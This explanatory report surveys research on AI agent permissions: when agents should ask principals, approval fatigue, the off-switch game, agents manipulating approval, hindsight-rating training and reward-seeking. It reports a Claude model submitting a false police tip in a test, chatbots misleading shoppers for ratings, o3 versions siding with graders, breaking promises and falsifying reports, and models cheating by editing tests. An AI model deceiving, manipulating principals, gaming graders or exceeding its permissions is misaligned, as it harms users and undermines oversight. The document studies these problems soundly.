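Listing what an agent must not do leaves gaps too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed that October. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it.

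The model had broad permission to perform tasks and arguably hadn't broken any of the listed rules. But hardly anyone who gives such permission would expect it to cover lying to the police. If an agent treats everything that isn't forbidden as allowed, its principal has to foresee every bad idea it might have.

### Learning from earlier decisions

If a principal hasn't stated her limits, an agent could try to infer them from what she has allowed before. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might use, such as a passport number for booking a flight, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. A language model then predicted each participant's decisions from their earlier ones, their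 background, and the decisions of people who had answered similarly.

The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% in the roughly one quarter of cases where the model was most confident. With no record of the person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Predicting "share" every time would have been more accurate, because people had chosen to share in 69% of these cases. Earlier decisions from one to four tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%.

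These figures cover only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total. The rest of the time, people wanted the assistant to ask again, so the study doesn't show how well a model can predict decisions that people prefer to make case by case. The model would also have shared 15% of the data that people had said never to share, which is a worse mistake than withholding data they were willing to share. Some people were much harder to predict than others. Accuracy was 49% for one person, who shared freely about travel and health but not about money or social life.

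A record of approvals can also mislead an agent trained on it, because the user may have approved requests only because they were tired of being interrupted. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The paper therefore advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

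Some permissions do follow from others. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, build this into their predictions. A user who lets an agent place an order must also let it add the item to the basket and use her card. The model estimates the chance *q* that she would allow the order if she had already allowed both of these steps, and then calculates

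P(order) = *q* × P(basket) × P(card).

If *q* is 0.8 and the other two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the chance that she allows the order is about 43%. The predicted chance that she allows the order can never be higher than the chance that she allows any step it requires. But multiplying the probabilities treats the two earlier permissions as independent. If everyone who would let the agent use their card would also let it fill the basket, the right answer is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

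An agent with permission to place the order can infer that it may also fill the basket, but it would be a mistake to infer permission to order from permission to fill the basket. Claude Code's check made a similar mistake when it accepted approval of a modest request as approval of a more drastic action.

### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent that is unsure whether it has permission can ask. In the OpenClaw study, which Pochampally led, students wished that an agent had shown them an email before sending it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how often ten language models would ask. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

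Many of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one detail, which shows what makes a model more cautious. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. In the first version, the agent would move a picture to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days. In the second, it would delete the picture permanently.

The models' decisions depended most on whether the user had asked for the action. When the user had asked for something narrower, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Among three computer science students who judged the same scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Every model was at least slightly more cautious when the consequences were permanent, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The OpenClaw students seemed to care a good deal about who would see the result, so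 a model that ignores this might well send an email they wanted to check.

The models' answers matched the students' majority answer between 51% and 73% of the time. A crude keyword rule matched it 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, though Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule changed its answer in only nine of the 48 pairs, so an agent can agree with people fairly often while ignoring most of the details that should matter.

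Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell furthest, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The reason is unclear because the task version differed in two ways that could each make a model less likely to ask. It did not mention permission, and it left the model to think of an action for itself. Real agents usually work under both conditions, so a developer who tests a model only by having it judge proposed actions may greatly overestimate how often it will consult users.

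When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to ask, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. Like Yang and colleagues' result, this suggests that models are much better at following limits than at guessing them. The right guess is less certain, because the three students often disagreed and were judging for an imaginary user rather than for themselves.

### When a question is worth the interruption

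Questions take up the principal's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose it thinks she would endorse an action with probability *p*. The action is worth *b* to her if she would endorse it and costs her *c* if she wouldn't. If the agent acts without asking, the average result is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If it asks, the interruption costs her *k*, but a careful principal will refuse what she doesn't want. The average result is then

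*pb* − *k*.

With *p* = 0.9, *b* = 10, *c* = 50 and *k* = 1, acting yields 4 and asking yields 8. Asking is better whenever the average loss it prevents, (1 − *p*)*c*, is greater than *k*.

This assumes that the principal spots every action she doesn't want. If she catches only a share *r* of them, asking yields

*pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*c* − *k*.

With the same numbers, she has to catch at least 20% of unwanted actions for the question to be worth asking.

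The August 2026 study of Claude Code gives one estimate of *r*, since its 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and the commands could not actually run. According to Anthropic, the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six did the tester reject a command that the check had allowed.

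When *r* = 0.136, asking yields 3.68, slightly less than acting without asking. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With this approval fatigue, people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them, so each question an agent asks may make the next one less useful.

People protecting their own files might read more carefully than the testers did, and someone who gets one question a week probably would, but a test environment can't settle this. The study's commands were also clearly dangerous, so the check could detect most of them without working out what the user had allowed. Its 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of how it handles a vague request. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it was making the check the default, though it still recommends that people review important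 changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

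The same formula can compare the check with a human principal. The table uses the same invented values for *p*, *b*, *c* and *k*. It assumes that running the check uses no resources and that wrongly blocking an action loses its whole benefit. The second assumption is harsh, because the agent can often get the benefit another way.

| Who decides | Unwanted actions caught | Wanted actions blocked | Average result |
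|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the agent acts | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| A careful principal | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
| A principal like the paid testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 3.7 |
| The check, on Anthropic employees' work | 83% | 0.4% | 8.1 |
| The check, with Yang and colleagues' vague requests | 33% | 42% | 1.9 |
| The check, with the limits stated | 92% | 2% | 8.4 |

The check is about as good as a careful principal when the limits are clear, but worse than no check when they are very unclear. In that case, the agent would do better to ask one good question about the limits at the start than to have a tired user or an unreliable check review every command.

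The rule also leaves out the principal's explicit instructions. If she has said "ask before you spend anything", the agent must ask, even if the calculation favours acting. Nor does the rule account for the fact that she may mind not being consulted about something she would have approved. If that reduces the value to her by *d*, acting yields only 4 − *d*, and even the inattentive principal is better off being asked if *d* is more than 0.32.

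Asking can't prevent every later regret either. In the traveller's case, the assistant estimated an 11.5% chance that she would eventually disapprove of the purchase. Most of that came from the possibility that the airline would restore her flight, which she could not have known at three in the morning. She would have refused only if she didn't want the seat even with the flight cancelled, a chance of about 5%, so even a carefully considered answer would have prevented less than half of the possible disapproval.

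### Rules written in advance

A principal could avoid most interruptions by deciding beforehand what to permit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent, with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated day in which the agent took 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for.

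One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

People who wrote rules blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those asked to approve each action and 54% for those with automated review. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable. The rules decided little in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked.

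This table shows how often each group approved the seven actions when they saw a prompt.

| Action | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
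| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of the gap arises because the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompts. But that can't explain the whole gap for the lounge pass. Thirty-one of the 35 rule-writers saw that prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks. Yan did not test this, and assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

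Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts phoning the airport as overreach because it was not part of the original task, but the agent had permission once a participant read the request and said yes. The agent may simply have had a good idea and checked it with the user, as it should. The overreach label does seem right for reading private messages, even if a hurried participant agreed to it.

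Rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time taken to write them. They would probably save more time over weeks of use. "Ask" was a reasonable answer for many participants, because a category such as "spending money" covers both an airport ride they needed and a lounge pass they might not want. Narrower rules, such as allowing rides under $50, might have let participants decide more in advance.

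### If the agent overestimates the loss

The decision to ask depends on *c*, which is partly a forecast of how much the principal will mind. People tend to overestimate how strongly others will react, and an agent might do the same. The table shows what the agent should do at different values of *p*, assuming *b* = 10, *k* = 1, and the option of doing nothing is worth 0.

| Principal and estimated loss | Do nothing if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Act if *p* is above |
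|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, *c* = 50 | 10% | 10% and 98% | 98% |
| Careful, *c* = 100 | 10% | 10% and 99% | 99% |
| Catches 13.6%, *c* = 50 | 83.1% | 83.1% and 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Catches 13.6%, *c* = 100 | 90.7% | 90.7% and 92.6% | 92.6% |

Doubling the loss *c* halves the chance of disapproval at which the agent should ask before acting. With a careful principal, that threshold falls from 2% to 1%. An agent that overestimates the loss will bother her with a few unnecessary questions, but it will rarely do worse than that.

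With the inattentive principal, the same mistake can stop the agent from helping at all. At *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 50, it should act. If it wrongly puts *c* at 100, it calculates that acting would yield −1 and asking −0.64, so it does nothing, and she misses out on an action worth 4 to her on average. Asking her is worthwhile only within a narrow range of *p*, because her answer adds little information.

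### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same choice in a more general form. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0.

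If she is rational, she lets the robot continue only when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, because the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. If *U* is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, acting yields 4 on average, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 9. This is one more than asking a careful principal yielded above, because the basic game subtracts nothing for interrupting her. Waiting loses its advantage only if the robot is certain whether *U* is positive or negative.

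The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that she lets the action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, waiting yields about 6.5 in this example, still better than acting. With β = 50, it yields about 3.6, and the robot does better to act. They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

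When the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

*S* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the robot's action as its value to her rises. Waiting is worth more when the robot is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on what is good for her, and less when the robot is already confident and she often overrules it for no good reason.

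The person in this model is most likely to be wrong when little is at stake, and she rarely allows anything disastrous. With β = 10, she would let the action worth −50 go ahead less than 1% of the time, but she would block the action worth 10 more than a quarter of the time. The paid testers, by contrast, approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. An agent that used the model to predict their behaviour would expect them to be reliable when much is at stake, so it would trust their approval of a dangerous command far too much.

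The agent also has to estimate how reliable its principal is. If it wrongly decides that she doesn't read its questions, it will stop asking them and miss the refusals that could have shown it was wrong.

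## Approval that the agent has itself influenced

In the off-switch game, the person's answer depends only on what the action is worth to her and on her own mistakes, not on how the robot asks. A real agent writes the question, chooses what to mention, and often reports the result. It can therefore bring about the approval it predicts by changing what the principal believes, wants or notices.

An agent's record of accurate predictions is weaker evidence of understanding than a weather forecaster's, because the agent can influence the approval it predicts. If rain falls on 90% of the days when a forecaster puts the chance at 90%, she knows something about the weather. If principals approve 95% of the time when an agent predicts 95%, the agent may understand them well, or it may just be good at persuading them to approve.

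### Beliefs, wants and attention

Suppose the assistant has bought the $600 seat and the airline has since restored the first flight. The assistant could win the traveller's approval by making up a claim that restored flights are usually cancelled again. She would then conclude that the second ticket was worth having.

The assistant could also have started influencing her much earlier, by spending the past year praising her whenever she paid to avoid uncertainty and reminding her of people who slept in airports. She would now care more about getting home on time and less about money. The assistant would have told her nothing false, and she would be sincerely pleased with the purchase.

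The assistant could instead send her the new boarding pass and file the airline's notice in a folder she rarely opens. She would then fly home on the new ticket and never learn that she didn't need it. With the numbers used earlier, hiding the notice raises the chance that she approves from 88.5% to 95%, although the assistant's decision is no better.

Telling her the truth would correct the false belief, and showing her the airline's notice would correct the omission. Neither would undo the change in what she wants, because she already has the facts and likes the result. As with the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, she is judging the choice by preferences that the choice itself changed.

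Some influence on approval is harmless or welcome. If an assistant truthfully explains that it bought the last seat before Thursday, the person it acts for will probably approve more, and with good reason. Influence can also be harmful without any plan to deceive. If raters give high scores to whatever leaves them pleased, training will reinforce false reassurance along with good work.

### Showing the rater what happened next

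Companies that run recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for each user, met this problem early. Systems built to get clicks favoured sensational headlines over good articles. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggested showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and asking them, after some reflection, how happy they were with it. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be unethical to let people follow bad medical advice just to collect their ratings.

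Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. In their model, a user talks to a chatbot and then acts on her own. What follows is worth

*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ)

to her. Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what she does, θ is her preferences, *r* is the reward she gets, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Her *foresight value* is the *U* she should expect if her beliefs at the end of the conversation are right. A rating given at that point mostly reflects her foresight value, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic.

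The *hindsight value* is also an expected *U*, but the state of the world comes from a world model, a program that predicts consequences without access to the conversation. The buyer's beliefs still affect what she buys, but they no longer affect how good it turns out to be. The rater sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating, called a hindsight rating.

For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest one has no resolution listed. Suppose that one in five such televisions has 8K, and that buying is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot falsely says it knows the television has 8K and she becomes 95% sure, her foresight value is

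0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90,

but the hindsight value is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60.

If the chatbot admits it doesn't know and she leaves without buying, both values are 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer immediately, but a lower one in hindsight.

The method removes the reward for optimistic claims, but it still needs a roughly accurate world model. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 70%, the hindsight value of buying would be 0.40, and training would reward the chatbot for selling her a television that probably won't suit her. But the chatbot could not raise that 0.40 by exaggerating, because its statements are not an input to the world model.

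The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the estimated difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. The error from stopping the simulation could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps, but only about 0.05 after fifty. A short simulation could therefore miss serious harm that comes late.

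Liang and colleagues tested this by training two small language models as shop assistants. A larger model played the customers, judged the service and simulated the outcomes. The assistants could see each product's features, but the customers could not. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

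When one of these models, Llama-2-7B, learned from immediate ratings, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases scored −0.71. When it learned from hindsight ratings, the satisfaction rating fell to 0.41 and the purchase score rose to 0.18. When the small model itself simulated the outcomes, the purchase score was still 0.12, so even a rough simulator was enough in this simple shop.

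### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and prices. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

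| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so someone who looked only at those ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. Higher immediate ratings went with better purchases for the second chatbot, but had no detectable relation to how good the purchases were for the first.

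But the shop was imaginary, and the researchers assigned the requirements. Nobody spent their own money or had to live with the television. The chatbots' answers were also written in advance, and the model behind them, Llama-3-8B, was small even for its time. A more capable model might find subtler ways to please a rater.

The experiment counted returning the product as regret. People would return a television that lacked the one feature they needed, whether or not they thought they had decided carelessly. The measure therefore mixes outcome regret with decision regret, and it can't detect delegation regret because participants made the purchase themselves. The experiment studied an adviser, and people might have different complaints about an agent that spends the money itself.

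Hindsight training also protects less against omissions than against false claims about the product someone buys. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained on hindsight ratings, said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked fine even though she had overpaid by $180. Showing the rater the facts about every product would catch this. Liang and colleagues found that ratings and purchase scores agreed in simulations with full information, but real customers seldom learn that much about the products they turned down.

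The method does not protect against changed preferences, because the formula for *U* uses the same θ throughout. If a chatbot persuades a customer that resolution hardly matters, she will be content with a worse television and give a high rating in hindsight.

### What people said in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It covered conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, those in which users handed their moral judgements to the model, and those in which they let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them. The first two kinds correspond roughly to changing what a principal believes and what she wants.

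A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. If a rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret ("I can't believe I listened to what you said"). The researchers did not interview anyone.

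Severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no case where a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that was not their own. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

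Many of the regretted actions were messages. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent their partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to word. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of similar size, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Most of these users still voiced the beliefs and did not express regret.

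The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so. The model's ratings were also imperfect. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. More importantly, regret is a poor way to detect false beliefs, because people who still hold them have no reason for regret.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, and users often expressed regret in these conversations.

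This doesn't prove that people liked being misled, since they may have been grateful for help with a painful subject and might have rated a more careful answer just as highly. The pattern held across topics, so it can't be explained simply by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. Whatever the reason for the high ratings, an agent that learns from them can't use them to tell when it has convinced someone of something false.

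Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations that invited an AI model to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model rated highest changed the share that took over the user's judgement very little. Users appeared to prefer such answers, whereas the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

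### Which of her preferences should count

If an agent can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

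In one mathematical model of the problem, the person's preferences, θ, change over time, partly in response to what the system does. In the simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it makes him enjoy them, and each later exposure scores 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

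Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final ones | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her initial ones | They can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
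| Those she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her to develop better ones |
| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do very little |
| Her present ones, looking only one step ahead | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
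| Every set she might come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Aiming at later endorsement means using the person's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider this even more permissive than adding up the person's satisfaction at each moment. Adding up satisfaction at least counts Bob's initial dislike against converting him, whereas under his final preferences even a system that plans only one step ahead should convert him. Carroll and colleagues see ordinary training on human ratings as similar, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

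Using her initial preferences doesn't always remove the motive to change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

Mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome. If the system had steered Bob toward piano lessons that he disliked at first and later loved, rather than conspiracy theories, many people would want it to persist. We judge the two cases differently because of what we think of conspiracy theories and pianos, which isn't represented in the numbers.

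The limit on preference shifts in Kanwal and Tran's framework would stop the assistant from slowly turning the traveller into someone who doesn't mind wasting $600. But it treats changes caused by piano lessons and by conspiracy theories alike, so someone still has to decide which changes are improvements. A travel assistant can manage this problem by using the preferences she had when she gave it the job and asking her before treating a change as permanent. The problem is harder for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because changing what people want may be part of its job.

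### Siding with the grader

So far, the agent has been trying to win the principal's approval, even if by the wrong means. Training can also teach it to seek the approval of a grader instead, usually an automated process that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, an agent that cares about users and one that cares only about its score will behave the same way.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or its users'. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style that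 its documents attributed to the grader, both are following the grader. The two preferences had to conflict because a model trained only on the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set users against leadership, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

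Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

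| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did when documents led it to believe the grader wanted the task finished, so those documents hadn't made it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though the documents behind that belief also described leaders who wanted the task finished. The gap also widened in a second test, on falsifying reports.

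These results don't show how often the models people use behave like this, because they come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions had received no safety training. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two of them on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding choice, the gap in favour of the grader over users rose from 29 to 83 percentage points in one model, but only from 0 to 7 in the other.

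Hindsight ratings wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. A model that optimizes for its score would learn to give honest advice when it predicts that the rater will see the outcome, but might give worse advice otherwise. Nobody has yet tested this on a model trained with hindsight ratings.

Better knowledge of the principal would not solve the problem either, because a model can understand what the principal wants and still follow someone else's wishes. Højmark and colleagues measured whose wishes the models followed, not how well the models understood them. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, and the model deliberately ignored the request because a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. Similarly, an assistant whose training had rewarded getting people home on the planned day could buy the seat even if it correctly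 predicted that the traveller would rather keep her $600.

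## How the prediction can be checked

If an assistant correctly predicts that a person will regret buying a seat but buys it for them anyway, the mistake is in its decision rather than its forecast. A reviewer who sees only the purchase can't tell this apart from a bad forecast, and one who sees only the forecast will miss the mistake. A fair test needs a record of both the forecast and the decision, made before anyone knows the outcome.

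An agent's stated probabilities and its decisions can respond very differently to the same evidence. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), language-model agents received fabricated evidence about events that nobody could have predicted. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48, so an audit of the probabilities alone would have missed nearly all of the effect.

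### Forecast, wait, ask

Before it acts, the agent writes down the action it proposes and the probability that the principal will endorse it. The forecast has to specify a question and a date, as in "88% that she will say she approves of the purchase, one week after the trip and knowing everything that happened." A forecast like "she will probably be fine with it" is too vague to check. The record should also include what the agent knew and what the principal had allowed, and the agent must not be able to edit it later.

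The principal then answers the same questions at fixed times, perhaps the next day, after a month and after a year. The times are fixed so that the agent can't choose to ask while she is still pleased. She should give separate answers about the outcome, the decision and the delegation.

The dates matter because regret changes over time. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of fertility decisions by women with cancer, mentions a recommendation to distinguish immediate from delayed regret. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, cite research in which people more often recalled regrets about things they had done when looking back over a week, but about things they had not done when looking back over a year. If principals feel the same way about their agents, ratings from a survey after a week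 will be too low for an assistant that buys and too high for one that waits.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, principals endorse about 80% of the actions to which it gives an 80% chance. The Brier score measures how far individual forecasts were from what happened. It is the average of

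(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the principal endorsed the action and 0 if she didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table works through 200 invented forecasts.

| Stated probability | Actions | Endorsed | Share endorsed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.0925 |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.1600 |
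| 50% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.2500 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.1443 |

In the first row, each of the 90 endorsed actions adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the error, and each of the other ten adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so those ten account for nearly all of it.

The agent's predictions are accurate for the middle group, slightly too high for the first, and much too high for the last. Predicting 90% for the first group and 30% for the last would have improved its overall score only to 0.135. Adjusting the percentages can't fix most of its error, which comes from not knowing which actions within a group the principal will endorse.

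Good calibration by itself is easy to achieve. An agent that predicted 75% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these 200 actions, but its predictions wouldn't help in choosing between them. Its Brier score would be 0.1875, which is worse than 0.1443.

The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of endorsement is *q* but states *p*. Its expected score is

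*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used it to train a small language model that played text games and shopped in a simulated web store. At each step the model stated the chance that it would eventually complete its task, and the training rewarded it for a small squared error. In one of the games, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. For the invented agent in the table, this gap is 0.065.

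### What to compare an accuracy figure with

Any accuracy figure for a surrogate or a digital twin should be compared with the accuracy of giving the same answer for everyone and with how consistently people repeat their own answers. The numbers in the next paragraph are illustrations, not findings.

If 70% of people refuse a certain treatment, a surrogate who predicts patients' choices correctly 68% of the time does worse than always predicting refusal. But if people asked twice give the same answer only 85% of the time, and we treat that as the highest attainable accuracy, she has reached 0.68 / 0.85 = 80% of it. A report that gave only the 80% would make her seem much more accurate than always predicting refusal, although she was slightly less accurate.

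The 85% is only a rough limit, because either of a person's two answers may be a slip, while a predictor has to match only one answer. If everybody has a settled view and gives it 92% of the time, their two answers will agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85), but a predictor that always gave each person's settled view would be right 92% of the time. The time between the two answers also matters. If the agent is forecasting a verdict a year away, researchers should measure how consistent people are over a year, not a fortnight.

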